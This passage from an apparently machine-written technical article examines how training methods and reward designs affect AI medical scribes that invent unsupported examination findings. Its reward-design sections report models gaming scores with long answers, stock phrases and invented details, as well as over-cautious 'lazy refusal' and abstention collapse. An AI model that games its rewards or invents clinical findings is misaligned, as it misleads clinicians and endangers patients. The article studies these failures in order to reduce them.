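| Prompt only | 29 | 4.08 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| Revised without a detector | 31 | 3.85 | 4.25 | 4.58 | 4.20 |
| Revised with the prompted detector | 22 | 4.13 | 4.48 | 4.53 | 3.95 |
| Trained on preference pairs | 15 | 4.40 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 3.90 |

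Preference training almost halved the hallucinations, while fine-tuning on clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled them. The preference-trained model scored at least as well as the original on all four qualities. It was less fluent than a model that uses a detector to revise each summary, but it doesn't need that extra step.

Unsupported statements fell from 21 to seven, but statements that contradicted the source stayed at eight. "Lungs clear" is an unsupported statement when the source contains no lung exam, so it belongs to the group that improved. In a similar example from the paper, a summary reports a negative leg ultrasound that does not appear in the source.

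The gains were less consistent in smaller models. Hallucinations, counted by a single clinician, fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B. The published figures are also for the best variant of the method, so they may overstate its benefit. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) also reports gains in nursing notes, where DPO largely eliminated extraneous content from a Mistral model's output.

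### Building pairs for blanks

The earlier *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) taught models to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. The researchers first had a model answer every question in its training set. They then added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it had got it wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. LLaMA 7B fine-tuned this way refused 97% of questions with false premises, against 18% after ordinary fine-tuning.

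A scribe needs a different training signal, because a model can describe how healthy lungs sound without having any evidence about a particular patient's lungs. Whether to leave a blank depends on the transcript, so the training examples should differ in their transcripts.

A developer could make such examples from the sore-throat visit by deleting the sentence in which the clinician says the tonsils are red, changing the target for the throat field, and leaving the rest of the visit unchanged. This design is hypothetical, and no study seems to have tested it on clinical notes.

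| Transcript | Preferred throat entry | Rejected throat entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | Tonsils red | Not documented in the recording |
| Throat finding deleted | Not documented in the recording | Tonsils red |

The temperature and the other fields stay the same. A model that always fills the throat field, or always leaves it blank, gets either the edited visit or the untouched one wrong. To get both right, it has to fill the field only when the clinician stated the finding.

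The untouched visit is necessary because, with the edited visit alone, the model could lower the DPO loss by never filling in the throat field. Suppose the model is trained on both visits but ignores the deleted sentence, so that training shifts it towards the blank by the same amount *d* in both versions. The two losses add up to −ln σ(β*d*) − ln σ(−β*d*), which is lowest at *d* = 0. Becoming more or less cautious overall therefore doesn't help, and the model can only lower the loss by treating the two transcripts differently.

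#### Details that could spoil the pairs

The clinician may mention the finding twice. If "that redness should settle in a week" stays in the transcript, the transcript still supports a throat finding, and the pair trains the model to leave a blank it should have filled. Removing every trace of a fact is hard, as Fox and colleagues found with finished notes.

The rest of the note may also depend on the deleted sentence. An assessment of tonsillitis is based partly on the red tonsils, so the developer has to check whether the edited transcript still supports the diagnosis.

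The rejected entry should be something the model would write. With the spoken finding removed from the transcript, the model is unlikely to write "tonsils red" and may well write "throat normal". Developers can run the current model on the edited transcript and use any finding it invents as the rejected entry, as the detector-guided method does with whole summaries.

The deleted finding should vary across pairs. If every edited visit lacks a throat finding, the model may learn to leave blanks only for throats. Other pairs can delete the temperature or the clinician's spoken "lungs clear". In some pairs, the developer can replace the throat finding with "I'll look at your throat next time", so that the correct status becomes "stated as not examined".

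#### Evidence from similar training

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built training examples in much the same way for models that call other programs. They had a language model remove one required detail from some requests that had contained everything a program needed. The right response to these was to ask the user for the missing detail instead of inventing it. Other examples asked for something the program couldn't do.

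They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a form of preference training. The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters. The first column scores how well it chose between calling the program, asking a question and declining. The second column gives its accuracy on a separate test where it should call the program.

| Training | Choosing the right response (F1) | Correct calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
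| Standard tool-calling examples only | 31.9 | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning with the new examples | 49.4 | 57.5% |
| Preference training with the new examples | 52.4 | 62.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model too cautious, and preference training avoided this. Half of the preference data trained against this caution by pairing a preferred complete call with a rejected output, which in some examples was the same call with a required detail removed. The equivalent in a medical note is rejecting a needless blank. The smaller, 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on correct calls still fell from 57.9% to 54.0%. Even after training, the models often made up the missing detail.

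Deleting one sentence from a transcript is probably better than deleting the whole transcript. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether a passage answers a question. For the unanswerable questions, one set of classifiers was trained with a related passage that lacked the answer, and the other with no passage. On new questions with passages, the first set ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones more reliably, scoring 0.947 against 0.923 for one model and 0.934 against 0.904 for another, where 0.5 is chance. The study did not train models to write, so it supports deleting one sentence only indirectly.

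### Needless blanks

Models tend to learn caution too broadly. In *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025), Llama models fine-tuned to extract fields from legal documents became more conservative and lost a substantial part of the usable information. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes both this problem and the opposite one, continued hallucination, in models trained to decline questions they can't answer.

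Offering a model an escape value such as "Unknown" can cause needless blanks. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models offered an "Unknown" option chose it for 34.5% of answerable items. The paper attributes most of the effect to instruction tuning, which seems to teach models that "Unknown" is often acceptable when a question takes some reasoning.

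*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains why this happens when training rewards both blanks and answers. The model earns credit for a blank just by declining, but it earns credit for an answer only if it accepts the evidence and answers correctly. The paper proposes adding irrelevant material to examples whose evidence is sufficient. For a scribe, the untouched visits should therefore include some where the clinician briefly mentions the red tonsils during a conversation about school holidays.

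Developers have to find the right mix of examples by testing. Ross and colleagues got their best fine-tuning results with two examples of a normal call for every one where the model should ask or decline. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that even training on a single problem for ten steps can change how often a model abstains. If a model invents fewer findings after such brief training, it may just have become more cautious in general, so developers also need to count needless blanks on untouched visits.

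The training method matters too, and its effect varies by model. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), DPO brought refusals to 89% in one model that reads images but only 31% and 40% in two others, while fine-tuning brought them to at least 84% in all three. Some responses both refused and answered. A scribe could likewise write "not documented" and then a normal finding, so there is reason to keep the automatic check on the status and finding fields after training. Developers can also use paired evidence in reinforcement learning, as *GRACE* (2026) does for questions about documents.

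### Errors copied from the detector

A model trained on a detector's output can learn the detector's mistakes, and current detectors make many. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested MedCat on AI-written summaries, it found 20% of the hallucinations, and only 3% of the statements it flagged were hallucinations. Preference training with MedCat still worked in the later study, probably because the model rechecked each flagged statement against the source before changing it. For one of the models in the study of clinicians' edits, GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians in 78% of the cases checked about whether an edit had support.

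Consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones. Suppose that 80% of otherwise identical pairs label the blank as preferred and 20% mistakenly label the finding as preferred. The DPO loss is then lowest when σ(β*d*) = 0.8. With β = 0.1, *d* is 13.9, which multiplies the odds of a blank by about a million. Developers stop training long before that point, but the model still learns to favor the blank, so the mistakes do little damage. If a detector instead makes the same mistake every time, all the pairs of that kind train the model toward the wrong choice.

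Detectors are likely to make two consistent mistakes with scribes. One that accepts only literal matches, like the strict judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, would teach the model to stop translating brand names. A lenient one would accept "lungs clear" as a standard phrase, so the finding would never appear as a rejected output and training would not discourage the model from writing it when no exam was done. Similarly, MedCat could pass an invented "no murmur" if the patient mentions her mother's heart murmur, because the term is in the source.

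Developers who use the constructed pairs do not have to rely on a detector for examination findings, because they deleted the finding themselves and know it is missing.

### New templates

None of the clinical studies shows that the training carries over to another kind of document. Jeong and colleagues trained and tested models only on summaries of hospital stays, and Seethakantha and colleagues only on summaries for patients. A clinic that customises its template may change the headings, the order of the fields and the wording of the escape value all at once.

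Results from question answering are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that *R-Tuning* generally carried over to an unseen set of questions. But when they trained on some subject areas and tested on others, LLaMA 7B separated its right answers from its wrong ones less well than after ordinary fine-tuning (74.6 against 78.1), while the 13B model did better (77.3 against 64.1). Even without a change of dataset, the best method in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) reached a correct abstention rate of only 72% to 73% on questions about short passages.

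Training can also make models favor particular wording. Ross and colleagues' trained models scored up to 14 points higher when a judge assessed their written answers than when the test measured the probability they assigned to fixed answers, apparently because they favored the phrasing they had seen in training. A scribe that has learned to write "not documented in the recording" might not choose null or "not assessed" when a template offers only one of those. In PhantomFill, several models already failed to use the escape value available to them.

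Developers can write the same pairs in several templates, with different headings and escape values, and keep some templates out of training. If the model invents more findings in the held-out templates than in the familiar ones, it has partly learned to leave blanks only in the formats it was trained on.

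## Rewards that make a blank worth more than a guess

Fine-tuning and DPO need somebody to prepare a better note in advance. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for whatever the model writes, so the scoring rule determines whether the model learns to leave the lungs field blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual rule teaches models to guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

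They compare this to school exams, where students who don't know an answer guess on multiple-choice papers and bluff on written ones. Suppose Model A always admits when it is unsure, and Model B is the same except that it guesses. Model B scores higher on nearly every benchmark, so developers who train for benchmark scores end up with Model B. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

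Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also suggests telling the model the penalty for an error. A test could then measure whether the model abstains more often when the penalty is higher.

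### The break-even point

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is more than zero when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*), so guessing pays above that probability and a blank pays below it.

| Penalty *k* | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
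| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so a penalty of 1/364 of a point for each wrong answer is enough to cancel the expected gain. Guesses that an examination finding was normal are much harder to discourage, because they are usually right.

The arithmetic in Kalai and colleagues' argument also applies to medical notes, though they don't make that application themselves. Assume that 95% of patients with a sore throat have clear lungs. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong finding, writing "lungs clear" without any evidence earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points on average, almost as much as a finding the clinician spoke aloud. A blank scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 19, or 99 if 99% of these patients have clear lungs.

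A penalty as large as 20 would also remove findings that the clinician did state, because an entry would raise the expected reward only if the model's confidence in it were above 95.2%. If background noise lowered the model's confidence that the clinician said "38.1" to 94%, leaving the temperature blank would give a higher expected reward.

Even then, if the patient's lungs are in fact clear, "lungs clear" earns full marks although nobody listened to them. The reward should instead depend on whether the source supports the entry. If *s* is the probability that it does and *k* is the penalty for an unsupported entry, the entry earns *s* − *k*(1 − *s*) on average. When nobody mentions the lungs, *s* is zero and the entry loses *k* points, so any penalty above zero makes the blank the better choice, however many patients have clear lungs.

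The table shows both rewards for the three draft notes from the sore-throat visit, using a penalty of 1 and assuming that the neck, heart and lungs each have a 95% chance of being normal.

| Note | Average reward for being true of the patient | Reward for support in the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 2.0 | 2 |
| Fully filled | 4.7 | −1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is based on the source, developers can choose *k* to set how sure the model should be of what it heard. At *k* = 3, the model should enter a muffled temperature only if it is at least 75% sure of the number.

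The penalty works only if the grader recognises unsupported entries. If an LLM judge accepts an invented "lungs clear" with probability *e*, and the penalty for a rejected entry is *k*, the entry earns *e* − *k*(1 − *e*) on average. With a penalty of 1, inventing the finding loses reward on average if the judge accepts it less than half the time. But if the judge always accepts the phrase because it is standard wording, *e* is 1 and no penalty can discourage the invention.

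Clinicians' notes are a poor answer key for the same reason. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 clinicians wrote "lungs clear" after visits where the transcript never mentions the lungs. If a model gained 1 point for matching their notes and lost 1 point for a mismatch, inventing the finding would earn it 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

### A reward with three levels

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with a reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer. It used *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the software scores each one. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The *advantage* of an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided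 by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both get −1 and neither becomes more likely. If the reward has three levels, with 0 for "I don't know", that response scores above the group's average of −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to give it. If a group contains a right answer and an "I don't know", the right answer scores higher, so abstaining becomes less likely. Wei and colleagues observed both effects during training.

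They tested the models on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents retrieved by a search. The table gives average results for the tests with documents, which are closer to a scribe's task.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
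| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None, prompt only | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Two-level reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Three-level reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The two-level reward nearly eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. The three-level reward produced less than half as many wrong answers as either alternative, but also 8 to 10 fewer right answers per hundred than the two-level reward. Some of those lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, while others were answers the model could have given, equivalent to needless blanks in a medical note.

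However, even when the model has documents to work from, this reward checks only whether the answer is right, so a model that ignores the documents and answers correctly from memory earns the full reward. A scribe trained this way could likewise earn points for writing "lungs clear" without evidence that the lungs were examined.

### Models that stop answering

The three-level reward can also make a model abstain far too often. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. Abstentions rose quickly early in training while accuracy fell. The researchers report that models trained this way often end up abstaining on every question, which they call the "abstention trap". All the answers in a group then get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning.

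Gao and colleagues traced the problem to the groups that contain abstentions. Early in training, most of these groups also contain wrong answers but no right ones, so abstaining earns the highest reward. For example, in a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of about 1.7. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.99 barely changes this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the gap between the rewards.

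Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group. If at least one is right, the model evidently can answer the question, so abstaining loses a point, just like a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns a point. In the first of two training stages, part of the data uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so that part doesn't push the model towards abstaining when a group has no right answer. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for all the data.

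The table shows results for Llama on Natural Questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that Gao and colleagues didn't use in training.

| Training | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Abstained | BioASQ: right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
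| Three-level reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

KARL recovered many of the right answers but also gave more wrong ones than the three-level reward. On BioASQ, it gave 18.7 more right answers and 5.5 more wrong ones per hundred questions. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 3.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and an invented aspirin allergy probably does more harm than that.

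The collapse isn't inevitable, since Wei and colleagues used the same reward on the same two model families and their models kept answering. Even in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the three-level reward did not produce total abstention, although Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 83.0% of the Natural Questions and got only 11.9% right.

#### When even a small reward is too much

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to search Wikipedia and then answer questions that need several facts. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention a fixed amount *r*, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above *r*. At *r* = 0.05, a model that is right about half the time should answer nearly everything, but their model abstained on 99.9% of the questions and got none right.

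The break-even point describes the best strategy under a given reward, but a model doesn't necessarily learn that strategy in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model falls into "lazy refusal" because abstaining takes much less work than searching. Fine-tuning the model first on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model prevented the collapse. Raising the fixed reward still lowered the share of right answers, which fell from 55.2% to 42.6% at *r* = 0.8.

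Their method, AWA-RL, sets a different reward for abstaining on each question. They first estimate the probability *p* that a model trained without abstention gets the question right, and treat anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is then 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question the model gets right a quarter of the time, this gives 0.75 with γ = 1 but only 0.24 with γ = 0.2, so a lower γ encourages the model to answer. The software also lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when it abstains less often.

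After the initial fine-tuning, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 cut wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. This trade-off is much better than that of any fixed reward tested, but the result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on one kind of task. The best γ also varies with the questions and the model.

The same reward can have very different effects on different models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.

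| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite 3.3 2B: said "I don't know" | Qwen 3 4B: said "I don't know" | Qwen 3 4B: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% | 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% | 10.3% |

The test had only about 100 questions, but the gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance. A vendor that switches models can't assume the old reward will still work.

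#### What this means for a scribe

These studies used questions that the models often got wrong. A scribe copying a spoken temperature usually gets it right, so most groups would contain a correct entry. Training would then discourage a needless blank. The collapse is more likely for findings the model usually gets wrong, such as those spoken while the patient is talking.

Both remedies could lead models to record more findings from examinations that were not done if developers keep scoring entries against the patient's true state or the clinician's note. With KARL, a single sampled "lungs clear" that matches the answer key would mark the field as one the model can answer, and a blank would lose a point. With AWA-RL, a 95% success rate would cap the basic reward for a blank at 0.05. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the advantage of abstaining by 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share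 of attempted answers that are right. At the same 95% success rate, the adjustment would be −0.9, which also discourages the blank. If the answer key comes from the source instead, no lung finding counts as right when nobody mentions the lungs, so all three methods favour the blank.

Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen a behavior the model never produces. When Jha and colleagues gave Granite 3.3 2B open-ended mathematics problems, only 0.03% of its answers were "I don't know", too few for the reward to have any effect, and after training there were none. The open models in PhantomFill that ignored the escape value have the same problem. A scribe built on such a model would first need fine-tuning on notes that contain blanks.

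The developer should choose the blanks in the training notes by checking the transcript, because random blanks would teach a scribe to omit findings that the clinician stated. Jha and colleagues replaced 30% of the training answers at random with "I don't know" before the reinforcement learning. On the mathematics problems, this cut wrong answers from 54% to 26%, but it also cut right answers from 46% to 35%.

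### Scoring a whole note

In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write SOAP notes. They based the reward on DocLens, which they adapted to compare each note with the source conversation rather than with a clinician's note. All of them work at Oracle Health, which sells medical record software.

GPT-4o listed the facts in each conversation once, before training. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote three notes for each conversation, and GPT-4o split them into claims to calculate claim precision and recall. The reward was 10 times the F1 score, and GRPO made the higher-scoring notes more likely. The researchers used 1,000 conversations, keeping a fifth for testing, and also tested the model on ACI-Bench.

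| Test set | Model | Claim precision | Claim recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out conversations | Before training | 0.844 | 0.646 |
| Held-out conversations | After training | 0.899 | 0.692 |
| ACI-Bench | Before training | 0.886 | 0.652 |
| ACI-Bench | After training | 0.908 | 0.697 |

The share of unsupported claims fell from 15.6% to 10.1% on the held-out conversations and from 11.4% to 9.2% on ACI-Bench. Recall also rose, so the model didn't improve its precision just by leaving more out. Giving no reward to notes with an F1 below 0.6 produced similar results with two passes through the data instead of three.

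The same judging method supplied both the reward and these scores, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what GPT-4o accepts. In a separate comparison on ACI-Bench, GPT-5 found fewer hallucinations and omissions in the trained model's notes. According to the abstract, GPT-5 also preferred those notes for factuality, but the detailed results show almost no difference on factuality. The study doesn't count examination findings separately.

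### How a checklist brings inventions back

A reward for completeness can encourage invention if its checklist contains examinations that are missing from the source. Suppose a checklist has 40 facts and a note contains 30 claims. The source supports 27 of those claims, which cover 27 of the 40 facts. The model could then add "lungs clear", which the source doesn't support.

| Note | Claim precision | Claim recall | F1 |
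| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 27/30 = 0.900 | 27/40 = 0.675 | 0.771 |
| "Lungs clear" added, lungs not on the checklist | 27/31 = 0.871 | 27/40 = 0.675 | 0.761 |
| "Lungs clear" added, lungs on the checklist | 27/31 = 0.871 | 28/40 = 0.700 | 0.776 |

If the checklist includes the lungs, the invented finding raises the score even though the judge correctly marks it as unsupported, because the gain in recall outweighs the loss in precision. Jhaveri and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their checklist from the conversation. A checklist taken from a clinician's note, or from a template with a heading for every organ system, would have it.

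They suggest that developers could adjust the reward for other goals, including "billing completeness". Such a reward could give the model an incentive to list more examinations, as the old US billing rules did for clinicians. They already tell the model that its score depends on covering "required clinical facts and headings", although they also tell it to include only correct and relevant facts.

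A safer checklist makes each examination item conditional. For example, a note would satisfy the lungs item if it reported the finding when the source contains one, or said "not documented in the recording" when the source has none.

#### Ways to exploit a penalty

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Baichuan ran into this problem with an earlier medical model, which answers health questions and interviews patients. The company trained it with fixed checklists written for each question, and the model learned to score well with long answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details. Once it met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the last few points, and these were more likely to be wrong.

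The obvious remedy is to subtract the share of claims that are false. *Baichuan-M3* describes two ways a model can exploit this penalty:

- *Dilution* means adding true but unimportant statements. An answer with two false claims out of 20 has an error rate of 10%. Adding 20 trivial true claims halves the rate, although both errors remain.
- *Conservatism* means saying less, so that there is less to get wrong.

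When scoring a medical note, the reward should leave explicit blanks out of the count, as claim precision does, so that a model can't offset unsupported claims by adding rows of "not documented". An overly cautious model would still write something like the empty sore-throat note, so the reward also needs to count omissions.

To limit dilution, the Baichuan team groups claims that mean the same thing and gives more weight to those central to the answer. To limit conservatism, it multiplies the penalty by a factor that rises with the answer's checklist score, from about 0.01 at a score of 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.99 at 0.95. The model therefore learns to give good answers before errors reduce its reward much.

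| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the factual reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

The factual reward roughly halved the false claims and lowered the score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, by about one point. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced false claims by a similar amount but made the answers much worse.

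This reward checks general medical knowledge against sources such as clinical guidelines, so it can't show whether anyone listened to a particular patient's lungs. The changing penalty also suits a scribe poorly. It would be almost zero for an invented finding in a note with a checklist score below 0.75, even though invented findings make an incomplete note worse.

The team also changes the checklist during training. Software looks for faults in answers that scored well and drafts new criteria, which human experts check before use. When the model stops breaking a criterion, the team retires it. A scribe vendor could use this method to add a criterion against recording examination findings in notes of telephone visits, but would be wise to keep testing for such findings after the model seems to have learned the criterion.

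### Rewarding pairs with different evidence

The deleted-sentence pairs described earlier for supervised training can also work with reinforcement learning. *EviBench*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, tests this with questions about products in online shopping videos, not with clinical notes. The training method is called EI-GRPO.

The benchmark has 3,182 multiple-choice questions, each with evidence such as product images, speech and a written description. In 2,514 of them the evidence is enough to answer, even if some sources are missing. In the other 668 the model should abstain, for example because a jacket's length is 52 cm in the size chart but 55 cm in the description. Besides the combined hallucination rate, the benchmark measures *correct abstention*, the share of the 668 where the model abstains, and *over-refusal*, the share of the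 2,514 where it abstains needlessly. Without special training, GPT-5.5 scored 97.0% on correct abstention and 16.2% on over-refusal.

#### How the reward works

EI-GRPO starts with a model fine-tuned on 7,996 examples, then trains it on pairs with the same question and answer options but different evidence. Removing the last source that supports an answer means the model should abstain. Removing a source that only repeats the others leaves the answer unchanged. For each pair, training follows these steps:

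1. The model writes two responses to each version.
2. The software scores each response for its chosen option, its assessment of the evidence, the sources it cites and its decision to abstain.
3. It caps the score of any response that abstains needlessly, and sets a lower cap for one that answers when it should abstain. An unsupported answer therefore costs more than a needless blank.
4. It combines each response to one version with each response to the other, giving four combinations. Each combination earns a bonus of up to 0.25 for the parts that are right in both versions.
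5. It compares each response only with the other response to the same version, and makes the better one more likely.

As with the deleted-sentence pairs, always abstaining or always answering doesn't pay, because either habit loses the bonus for that decision.

The researchers tested the method on four models. Each cell gives correct abstention first and over-refusal second.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning only | Standard GRPO | EI-GRPO without the bonus | EI-GRPO |
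| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 53.0% / 22.5% | 48.7% / 21.8% | 49.9% / 22.2% | 59.1% / 15.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.2% / 13.4% | 84.4% / 14.6% | 84.2% / 14.2% | 89.1% / 11.2% |
| TLive-Omni-4B | 92.2% / 29.1% | 88.9% / 29.3% | 91.5% / 29.2% | 98.8% / 27.3% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 86.4% / 26.0% | 89.7% / 28.0% | 88.3% / 25.7% | 94.6% / 26.0% |

Compared with fine-tuning alone, EI-GRPO raised correct abstention by 6 to 8 percentage points on all four models. Over-refusal fell on three of them and stayed the same on the fourth, TLive-Omni-9B. The models therefore got better at judging when to abstain, rather than just abstaining more often. DPO on the same questions lowered correct abstention on three of the four models, so its success in clinical summaries may not carry over to decisions about when to abstain.

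Without the bonus, most of the gain in correct abstention disappeared. The researchers also tried three smaller changes: using only two of the four combinations, giving both responses in a combination the same credit, and awarding the bonus only when both responses were entirely right. Each change alone lowered correct abstention to within about two points of the fine-tuning result. Such sensitivity to every part of the method is surprising, and another group should repeat the experiment before developers rely on these details.

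#### From product questions to examination findings

Of the 668 EviBench questions that call for abstention, 426 involve conflicting evidence and only 242 involve insufficient evidence, which is the problem a scribe faces with a silent examination. EviBench's instructions also specify which sources are available, whereas nothing in a transcript marks a silent examination. Each question asks about one product fact, while a note requires dozens of separate decisions.

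TLive-Omni-4B's results show why developers need both measures. After training, the model abstained correctly in 98.8% of cases but still refused more than a quarter of the questions it had enough evidence to answer. A scribe with the same rates would almost never invent a finding, but it would omit more than a quarter of the findings the clinician said aloud.

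## Source quotes, better recordings and clinician review

A clinic that buys a finished AI scribe can't retrain it, but the clinic and the vendor can add checks. They can require an exact quote from the transcript for every entry in the note. This blocks findings that have no source in the transcript, but not findings that cite the wrong sentence. Clinicians can also capture more evidence in the recording, or fill the gaps themselves during review. Review alone is a weak safeguard. In a test with planted errors, physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

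### Requiring a quote for every entry

In *AegisVox*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested a system that disguises voices and names in recordings of medical conversations so that researchers can share the audio. To check whether the clinical facts survived, they had GPT-5.4 write a note from each transcript. They instructed the model never to infer missing diagnoses, examinations or tests, and to support each item with an exact, unbroken quote. The model was allowed to leave sections empty.

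Software can enforce part of this rule without an LLM judge by searching the transcript for the quote and rejecting the entry if the words aren't there. In the sore-throat visit, "tonsils are red" is in the transcript, so the throat finding stays. There is nothing to quote for the lungs, so the program enters "not documented in the recording".

Exact matching can also remove true findings. If the clinician says "the tonsils are, um, quite red" and the model tidies this to "the tonsils are quite red", the search fails and the field is needlessly left blank. For some of their notes, Singh and colleagues used software to divide the transcript into numbered pieces. The model gave the number of the piece that supported each item, and the software looked up the words. This prevents the model from misquoting the transcript, though it can still choose the wrong piece.

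The quote should not be a required field, because a model with no evidence may then supply the nearest sentence it can find.

Singh and colleagues were testing altered audio rather than the quote rule, so their results don't show how many inventions the rule prevents. Their notes also had no section for the physical examination. Of 1,560 attempted notes, 120 (7.7%) were still invalid after the allowed number of tries. Bad quotes are only one possible cause, but a clinic that rejects invalid drafts has to expect that some visits will have no draft.

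A note can be wrong even when every item has an exact quote from the transcript, because the transcript may contain errors. For 314 conversations, GPT-5.4 compared notes from two versions of the disguised audio with facts from the original conversations. It classified 1.3% of the facts as contradicted by the notes from one version and 1.8% by the notes from the other. Some of these errors probably began in speech recognition.

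Interpreters can introduce errors in the same way. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on recordings of five scripted Spanish and English visits, with 20 interpreter mistakes written into the scripts. If an interpreter changes a dose, the transcript contains the wrong dose, and a quote from it will support the error.

### Real quotes that support something else

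Suppose an AI scribe writes "lungs clear" and has to cite a sentence from the transcript. Each of the five quotes below could appear there, so a search for the quote's exact words would accept all of them.

| Quote | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| "My GP listened to my chest last week and it was clear" | An earlier examination, as the patient remembers it |
| "I'm not short of breath" | The absence of a symptom |
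| "I'll have a listen to your chest" | A plan to examine the lungs |
| "Okay, that's fine" | Nothing in particular |
| "Your lungs are clear" | The finding |

The rash that a scribe recorded as an examination finding after a telephone call would also pass, because the patient really did describe it.

Singh and colleagues have another prompt, for listing the facts in a conversation, whose labels could separate these cases. The model marks who stated each fact, whether it is past or current, and whether the speaker reported, observed, assessed or planned it, or ruled it out. When the model quotes a "yes" or "okay", it must include enough of the question to make the answer clear. A separate prompt forbids recording a patient's symptoms or earlier procedures as current actions.

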